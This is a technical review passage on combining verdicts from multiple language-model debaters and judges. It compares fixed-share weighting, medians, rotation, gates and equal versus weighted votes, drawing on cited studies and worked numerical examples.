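Step 2 is the shrinkage formula, but the system applies it after every question and carries the result forward. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) points out that no weight can then fall below α / n.

The floor helps when an old record has become misleading. Suppose debaters A and C start with equal weights, and each mistake halves a debater's weight before dividing the weights by their total. C gets ten questions in a row wrong while A gets them right. The subject then changes, and C is always right while A is always wrong. C needs eleven questions to overtake A without sharing, but three with α = 0.1.

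In *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), fixed share was used to combine forecasts of hard-drive failures. With quarterly forecasts, it beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 points on a logarithmic score for nearly every setting tested, as long as the system shared at least a small part of the weight. Always following the forecaster with the best record so far scored 58 points below the best single forecaster with quarterly forecasts and 408 points below with yearly ones. These comparisons are with single forecasters, so they don't show that fixed share beats an equal average. Unlike debaters, the forecasters also didn't argue with each other.

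Fixed share gives every debater a minimum weight but doesn't directly cap the largest. With three debaters, A's weight can still reach 1 − 2α/3, so only an α above 0.75 would always keep it below half. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes a variant with a hard floor that makes the smallest adjustment needed to meet it. With a floor of 0.15, C would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, while A and B would fall to 0.661 and 0.189.

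The drawback of a minimum weight is that poor debaters always keep some weight. A debater already near the minimum can keep misleading the others while losing almost no more weight.

### Medians and trimmed averages

If several assistants score the same argument, the system can take the median, the middle score, instead of the mean. When one assistant gives 0.6 and four give 0.1, the mean is 0.2 and the median is 0.1. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme scores and averages the rest. Both methods reduce the effect of a few wildly wrong scores, such as the zero that a program may record when it can't read an assistant's output.

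*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses five models to rate medical answers, overstates this protection. It claims that two bad scores leave the result equal to the median of the other three, which is true if one bad score is too high and the other too low. But if the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and both bad ones are 1.0, the median of all five is 0.3 instead of 0.2. Two bad scores can move the result to the edge of the reliable range, but not beyond it.

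Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, compared several ways of combining scores from 13 open models. They point out that trimming requires guessing how many scores are bad, and a wrong guess either leaves bad scores in or discards good ones. They prefer the geometric median, which treats each assistant's marks on all the criteria as one point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the assistants' points. Suppose an argument deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both evidence and logic, and an assistant gives it 0 and 5. Each mark is possible by itself, but the pair is far from the correct marks.

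When Acharya and colleagues replaced some scores with random combinations of the lowest and highest marks, the geometric median was about 19% more accurate than the mean. When the errors were ordinary random noise, the mean was the most accurate. The geometric median's largest gains in the paper, where it was more accurate by orders of magnitude, came from tests that inserted scores far outside the allowed range. A designer can prevent such errors by rejecting out-of-range scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of three assistants can shift the mean by at most a third.

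The choice of rule affects many ordinary scores too. *DLawBench* (2026) compared the median and the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores for legal consultations. On the two criteria that depend most on professional judgement, switching rules would have changed more than half of the results by over 0.05. If two models give a lawyer's memo a 1 for meeting a requirement and a third gives it a 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. The comparison doesn't show which rule is more accurate.

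A median discards a correct score if only one assistant gives it. In the contract example, if one assistant accounts for the exception and gives A's argument 0.2 while two others give it 0.8, the median is 0.8. A median also can't correct a bias that the assistants share, so a debater could exploit that bias by writing in a style that most of them score highly.

For yes/no answers, taking the unweighted median of the debaters' answers is the same as an equal vote. A weighted median does not limit A's influence in the example, because a debater with more than half of the weight always supplies the median.

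### Repeated and reordered scorings

Averaging k independent scorings of the same argument divides the standard deviation of the random error by the square root of k. If a score typically varies by 0.15, the average of five varies by about 0.07. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini gave a verdict other than their usual one in 13.6% of identical comparisons. The majority verdict needed 11 runs to match the verdict of 50 runs 95% of the time, and 15 runs for the least stable questions.

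Scores vary more between models than between runs of the same model. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test for the German public sector, the spread between three scoring models was two to four times the spread of one model over ten runs. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 7B rated its own answers at 8.02 on average on a ten-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them at 5.99, a gap that more runs of either model would not close.

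Zhu and colleagues rotate through a panel of scoring models instead of using one throughout. With five scorings per question, a single scorer disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of samples. Rotation reduced this to 20% with the same number of scorings. It does not remove bias that the whole panel shares.

When assistants rotate, each should score all the debaters in a round. A lenient assistant that scores every debater raises all the scores, which changes the weights only a little. But if it scores only A while a strict assistant scores B, A gains weight relative to B because its scorer was more lenient.

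Rotating the order of the arguments balances their positions but not their relative order. With three debaters, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each debater in every position once, but A comes before B in two of the three orders, B before C in two, and C before A in two. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, show that this kind of circular order effect remains after rotation, and that adding the reversed orders removes it. For three debaters, that means using all six orders.

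When questions have more options, averaging over a carefully chosen set of orders removes most of the variance due to order without extra computation. On multiple-choice questions with six options, six rotations left 13.5% of this variance in Qwen3.8-27B's average answer, while six orders chosen to include reversals left 5.2%. Across seven models, the chosen orders improved accuracy by only 0.7 points over rotation. The average approaches the model's preference over all orders, which can still be wrong.

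Repeated and reordered scorings take little weight from a debater that really is better, because they don't push the weights towards equality. Their main drawbacks are expense and time. A debater can still exploit any bias that the assistant shows in every run. *VoirDire* (2026) addresses this by changing surface features such as length and formatting while trying to keep the quality the same, then giving less weight to scorers whose scores shift in response. This improved accuracy by up to 5.3 points over other ways of combining scores. Weights fixed in advance, as in DECOMPR, don't depend on style.

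### Gates and the jump at the threshold

A gate keeps an argument or a round if its score meets a threshold, and gives it no weight otherwise. It can remove clearly bad material completely, whereas averaging only dilutes it. In MACI, an argument must score at least 0.50 for evidence and 0.30 for overall quality, and both thresholds can rise during the debate. Removing the evidence gate lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, more than replacing the weights with equal ones did.

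A gate can create the dependence on one debater that damping is meant to prevent, because a debater scoring just below the threshold t loses all its weight. Suppose t is 0.80, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.79. Without the gate, weights proportional to the scores would be 0.506 and 0.494. With it, A gets all the weight. If scores typically vary by 0.05 between runs, the verdict could easily switch from one debater's answer to the other's.

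A gradual gate avoids the jump. For example, an argument's weight could be 0 at 0.70 or below, 1 at 0.90 or above, and rise linearly in between. A would then have a weight of 0.55 and B a weight of 0.45. Jin and colleagues' high and low confidence marks also change suddenly, but they only label the text without removing it.

In *Tool-MAD*, the gate applies to a whole round. If a debater's answer falls below the threshold for relevance or for agreement with the evidence, the round is inconclusive and the debate continues. The threshold for relevance is 0.8 because most answers score higher, so the gate rejects few of them. This doesn't show whether answers above 0.8 are more often right. A losing debater could also exploit the rule by giving irrelevant answers to delay a verdict.

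A gate can also protect debaters from late pressure. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, had models debate questions about images and measured each debater's uncertainty from its token probabilities. If the uncertainty rises enough by the last round, the system replaces the debater's final answer with the one from its most confident earlier round. The rule is:

final uncertainty − lowest earlier uncertainty > 0.5 × standard deviation of the debater's uncertainty over all rounds

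This threshold is easy to pass because it shrinks when the uncertainty varies little. In a two-round debate, any rise in uncertainty passes it. In a three-round debate, uncertainty values of 0.200, 0.201 and 0.202 are enough to trigger the replacement. In short debates, the rule therefore comes close to always using each debater's most confident answer. That would help when a debater had switched from a correct answer to the majority's wrong one, but it would also undo a switch to a correct answer if the debater's uncertainty rose. The full system, which also chooses the image resolution for each debater, improved accuracy by 1.5 to 3.2 points over other debate methods.

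### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on whether the designer expects intermittent errors or errors that always favour the same debater. Only a cap firmly limits the effect of the second kind. A designer can also combine the methods, for instance by averaging repeated scores and then capping the weights.

| Method | Error it reduces | Price if A really is better | How a debater could exploit it |
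|---|---|---|---|
| Running average of scores | One-off scoring mistakes, especially in the last round | A gains weight slowly | Argue well early and mislead late |
| Shrinkage or a power below 1 | Errors in estimated reliability | A loses part of its deserved weight | Overstate its reliability further, or enter several times |
| Cap | A lasting overestimate of one debater | A loses disagreements it should win | Work with other debaters on the same side |
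| Floor | Records that are out of date | Poor debaters keep some weight | Keep misleading once its weight is near the floor |
| Median or trimmed average of several assistants' scores | A few wildly wrong scores | A lone assistant that recognises A's quality has no effect | Write in a style that most assistants like |
| Repeated scoring | Random variation between runs | Little, apart from the extra cost | Use a style that the assistant always prefers |
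| Reordered scoring | Effects of position | Little, apart from the extra cost | Use a style that works in any position |
| Gate | Clearly bad arguments or rounds | One low score can exclude A | Aim just above the threshold, or push a rival below it |

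## Whether weighted verdicts beat equal votes

Several methods for limiting one debater's influence make the weights more equal. A designer could go further and give every debater an equal vote, which would at least avoid errors in estimating the weights.

A designer who weights debaters' votes has to estimate the weights, and every estimate contains some error. Equal votes are the better choice only if these errors lose more accuracy than the correct weights would have gained. Whether they do depends on the debaters and on how many graded answers the designer has.

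### What it costs to estimate a weight

Forecasters met this problem decades ago. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts. Later comparisons found plain averages hard to beat, and Clemen reported in a 1989 review that they often did as well as more elaborate combinations. A short derivation for two forecasters explains how this can happen:

1. Suppose each forecaster's errors average zero. Let a and b be the variances of their errors, and c the covariance between them. If the first forecaster has weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is V(w) = w² × a + (1 − w)² × b + 2 × w × (1 − w) × c.
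2. This is smallest at w* = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c).
3. Any other weight adds (w − w*)² × D to the variance, where D = a + b − 2c is the variance of the difference between the two errors. Equal weights therefore cost (0.5 − w*)² × D.
4. An estimated weight costs its own squared error times D. It beats equal weights only if it typically misses w* by less than 0.5 does.
5. Estimating w* amounts to fitting the slope of a regression. With n graded forecasts, the squared error of the estimate averages about V(w*) / (n × D), so the cost of estimation is about V(w*) / n.

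For example, suppose a is 1, b is 1.5 and c is 0. The best weight for the first forecaster is 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.6, only 4% lower than the 0.625 from equal weights. Estimated weights therefore need more than 0.6 / 0.025 = 24 graded forecasts to beat equal ones. With nine forecasters, there are eight weights to estimate instead of one, and the error in estimating each adds about the same variance. If the possible gain were the same size, estimated weights would then need about 192 graded forecasts to beat equal ones.

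According to *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), equal weights are best for an average of any number of sources exactly when each source's variance plus its covariances with all the others comes to the same total. Sources of unequal accuracy can meet this condition. If A has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with both B and C, while B and C have variances of 1.2 and a covariance of 0.3 with each other, all three totals are 2. A is the most accurate, but it shares so many errors with the others that giving it extra weight would not improve the average.

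In a yes/no vote, errors in the weights matter only when they change which answer wins. In the earlier example, B and C are right 70% of the time. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether A is right 80% or 90% of the time. The designer follows A if A was right at least 84.5% of the time in its record, and otherwise takes an equal vote.

| Graded answers from A | Average loss if A is really at 80% | Average gain if A is really at 90% | Probability of 90% at which weighting breaks even |
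|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 points | 2.8 points | 28% |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 3.1 points | 10% |

Even a short record is worth using here if there is a fair chance that A is much better than the others. With three copies of one model, that chance is very small, so an equal vote is the sensible default.

### Nine models with about two votes between them

These calculations assume that the debaters err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far this assumption fails for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered separately, without debating.

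Three of the four datasets test reasoning about short texts. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. For all three, the right answer is the one most of 100 people chose. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot responses is better. Kohli used 1,000 questions from each dataset.

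To express how much the models' errors overlap, Kohli calculated a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, they have k / (1 + (k − 1)r) effective votes. On MNLI, r was 0.391, so the nine models had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

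This is a different quantity from the effective number of sources used earlier, which depends only on the weights and would be 9 here. If all pairs of models are equally correlated and equally accurate, one formula covers both:

effective votes = 1 / (r + (1 − r) / N)

N is the effective number of sources. If unequal weights cut N from 9 to 4.5, the number of effective votes falls only from 2.18 to 1.90. Shared errors therefore weaken one of the main arguments for equal votes, because they leave much less independent error for an equal vote to average out.

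The overlap greatly reduced accuracy. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on MNLI, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent models with the same individual error patterns. All nine models were right on 290 questions and wrong on 51. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of this reflects the questions, because the human majority was often narrow. Of the 51 questions that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement. When models all side with a large human minority, they are counted as sharing an error, even if the question has no clear answer. But the number of effective votes was still only 2.67 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench.

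Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and averaged 0.39 between models from different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. A rule that limits the combined weight of debaters built on one model, such as MiniRep's, would miss most of this overlap. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation further and reduced the effective votes to 1.94.

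### Why accuracy weights changed almost nothing

Kohli compared an equal vote with two kinds of weights, each fitted on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest:

| Dataset | Equal vote | Weights from accuracy | Weights from correlations | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 88.7% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
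| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% |

Weighting votes by accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated errors, but the MNLI result has a simpler explanation. The models' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so weights proportional to accuracy were nearly equal. Any five models outweighed any other four, and any four outweighed any three, so the weights could only break ties, and 11 of the 1,000 questions were tied. Log-odds weights for three possible answers would also have changed only the ties.

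The last column shows that giving all the weight to the best model would have improved accuracy over equal votes by 2.5 to 6.5 points on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. The best model's accuracy would have justified relying on it this heavily. But it is hard to know which model to follow. Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third, but Claude was the best on SNLI and RewardBench. Choosing a model by its record on the wrong kind of question could easily have led to the wrong choice.

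### Weights from an estimated correlation matrix

Kohli's second method is meant to give less weight to models whose errors overlap. It inverts the matrix of correlations between each pair of models, then sums each model's row in the inverse to get its weight. These weights beat the equal vote on three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and lost to it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

Inverting a matrix is the equivalent of dividing by a number, and when sources are highly correlated, that number is close to zero. The formula for two forecasters has the same weakness. Suppose their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1:

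| Correlation between errors | Weight of the first | Weight of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 1.38 | −0.38 |

If the true correlation is 0 and the designer estimates 0.05, the weights hardly change. If it is 0.90 and the designer estimates 0.95, the second forecaster's weight goes from almost zero to negative, so its forecast counts against its own answer. Small errors in the estimates have a large effect here because the denominator, a + b − 2c, is small (0.23 at a correlation of 0.90 and 0.12 at 0.95).

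The correlations between Kohli's models were lower than this, but there were 36 to estimate. With nine models, one model's errors can also be fairly predictable from the other eight together, even if no pair is highly correlated. Kohli suggests that the weights on AlphaNLI fitted chance patterns in the sample.

A correlation matrix also doesn't show which model is more accurate. When applied to only Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using their published correlations on MNLI, the method gives them weights of 0.29, 0.36 and 0.35. Claude is the most accurate of the three but gets the least weight because its errors overlap most with the others'.

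### When a weaker model deserves some weight

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) works out how accuracy and shared errors together determine whether a weaker model helps. Two models each answer a question many times. For each possible answer, the system adds the share of times each model gave it, with a chosen weight on the weaker model's share. If the stronger model's answers are split, the weaker one can change the result.

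Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions and model B on 70%, with independent errors. Adding B's vote can help on the 14% of questions that only B gets right, but it can hurt on the 24% that only A gets right. It improves accuracy only if the combined vote follows B more than about 1.7 times (24/14) as often on the first group as on the second. If the errors overlap so much that only B is right on just 7% of questions, then only A is right on 17%, and the ratio has to be more than about 2.4. Both calculations ignore rare cases in which combining the answers changes the result although both models were right or both were wrong.

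Ali tested a rule based on these quantities on ten open models, after calibrating it on one set of science questions. The rule's predictions of which pairs would gain most had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual gains on that set, 0.51 on a second set of science questions and 0.84 on digital forensics tasks. The plain correlation between two models' errors explained at most 9% of the variation in gains. A designer can therefore treat a low number of effective votes as a warning about how much a majority is worth, but can't use it to choose which debaters to keep.

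### Tests in which weights helped

Yu and colleagues found larger gains from accuracy weights than Kohli did. They gave the same model eight different prompts for each question and combined the answers. They tested 60 pairings of five models with 12 benchmarks. Weighting each prompt by its accuracy added an average of 4.4 points in the seven pairings where accuracy differed most between prompts, and 1.1 points in the other 53.

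These figures are too optimistic, because Yu and colleagues calculated the weights from the same questions they tested them on. When they weighted eight answers to an identical prompt in the same way, accuracy still changed by −0.7 to +1.8 points, although no answer had any real advantage over another. Much of the 1.1-point gain could therefore come from fitting the weights to chance differences, but the 4.4-point gain is probably too large for that. A designer who had to estimate the weights from other questions would still gain less than reported.

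Different prompts reduced the correlation between errors in 55 of the 60 cases, by 16% on average, but average accuracy in each subject area changed by less than two points. Giving debaters different roles or instructions may well make them more independent without making their verdicts much better.

Peng and colleagues provide better evidence from their study of forecasts, because they tested the fitted weights on separate data. A fitted average was at least as accurate as both of its members for 95.7% of pairs, compared with 65.7% for an equal average. The conditions were favourable because each pair had roughly 500 or more graded forecasts from which to fit only two numbers. By the rule derived above, even an improvement of about 0.4% would have offset the error added by estimating them.

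Two features of the test may exaggerate the advantage. The fitted weights could also recalibrate the forecasts, although Peng and colleagues report that recalibration alone can't generally explain the gains. In the main test, they seem to have split the data without keeping related questions together, such as whether it will rain in two cities and whether it will rain in only one of them. Using more than two forecasters helped little. A fitted average matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 of 16 comparison groups with two forecasters, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

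In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) fitted weights for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 160 prediction-market questions and tested them on 94 later ones. He scored forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The equally weighted average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, and the weighted combination scored 0.241.

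Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The equal average did worse than that, and the weighted combination did only slightly better. Much of the gain from weighting probably came from making the forecasts less extreme, since a far simpler formula, based on the difference between two models' forecasts, scored 0.243 and can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%. The weighted combination still contained some information about which statements were true. It ranked a true statement above a false one 63% of the time, while the equal average did so about half the time.

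Douven also looked at which models received large weights, whether positive or negative. The size of the weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how independent a model's errors were, and −0.08 with its individual accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. This fits the formula for two forecasters, in which the covariance matters as much as the variances. But with only 15 models, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.48 about 7% of the time.

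### Scores, confidence and majority votes in debates

None of these models debated, but Bilgin and colleagues compared ways of reaching a verdict in debates. They used teams of three, five or seven debaters and 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table averages their published results over the datasets and team sizes and gives each method's difference from a majority vote in percentage points.

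| Debaters | Verdict from the assistant's scores | Verdict from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Mixture of the three small models | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Deciding by stated confidence did no better overall than majority vote, and it used more tokens. Debates under the confidence rule always ran for five rounds, while those under majority vote stopped as soon as more than half of the debaters agreed. On MMLU, three GPT-5-mini debaters wrote 5,885 tokens per question under the confidence rule and 1,369 under majority vote.

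The assistant's scores helped mainly with the weakest debaters. The largest gain was 9 points, for seven copies of Phi-4-mini on MMLU. The assistant, GPT-5-mini, answered 90.8% of these questions correctly by itself, while the debate it scored reached the right answer 68.2% of the time, so asking it directly would have worked better. It may have recognised the right answers rather than the better arguments. When GPT-5-mini scored copies of itself, its scores never improved on a majority vote by more than 0.8 points.

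The mixed team should have been the best case for weighting, because its members differed most in accuracy. Working alone on MMLU, Phi-4-mini answered 55.0% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 71.6%. Weighting by the assistant's scores or by stated confidence didn't make use of that difference. Weighting by past answers might have, but Bilgin and colleagues didn't test it.

The scores also decided only some of the verdicts. If all debaters agreed in the first round, the debate ended without scoring. If the scores favoured different answers in the first two rounds, or tied, the system used a majority vote instead. The differences in the table are small partly because the methods had to agree in these cases.

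### Which results carry over to debate

Weighting helped most in these tests when the sources differed clearly in accuracy or in the kinds of errors they made, and when the designer had hundreds of graded answers for each weight. It helped little when accuracies were close. When some debaters share more errors than others, weights based on accuracy alone can count one opinion several times, because each of the similar debaters gets full credit for it. Correcting for this overlap takes even more graded data.

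The drawbacks of estimating weights apply directly to debate, since they don't depend on how the debaters reached their answers. Debaters probably share errors at least as much as the measurements suggest, because Kohli's models answered alone, while debaters read each other's arguments. Batra and colleagues estimated that three copies of a model gave about one independent opinion after repeated debate. In *POIROT*, where models vote on the cause of a system's failure, sharing assessments before a private vote made the models converge on the same answer, often a wrong one. The version without sharing or questioning beat a single evaluator in all nine comparisons, and the full version did so in eight.

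The gains from weighting are less likely to carry over, because debate leads debaters to agree and weights can't change a unanimous verdict. When Sun and colleagues ran *ReConcile* for five rounds, all the debaters agreed on 99% of questions, so weights could have changed the verdict on at most 1%. A debater's record also depends on which of its answers the designer grades. A weak debater that usually adopts the group's answer will look almost as reliable as the group if the designer grades its final answers, but much less reliable if the designer grades its first ones.

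A designer with good records may therefore do better to weight the answers debaters give before reading each other's. When debaters are assigned sides, the weights need to come from scores for the current argument instead, and there is little evidence that such weights help. MACI lost 3 points when Chang and Chang replaced its weights with equal ones, but the published tests of Debate-Feedback and CortexDebate don't compare a weighted vote with an equal one.

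Gains of a percentage point or two are also hard to confirm. On yes/no questions, when a weighted and an equal vote disagree, exactly one is right, so only these disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. If the two votes disagree on 50 of 1,000 test questions, the weighted vote would have to be right on at least 33 of those 50, a gain of 1.6 points over the full test, before chance became an unlikely explanation.
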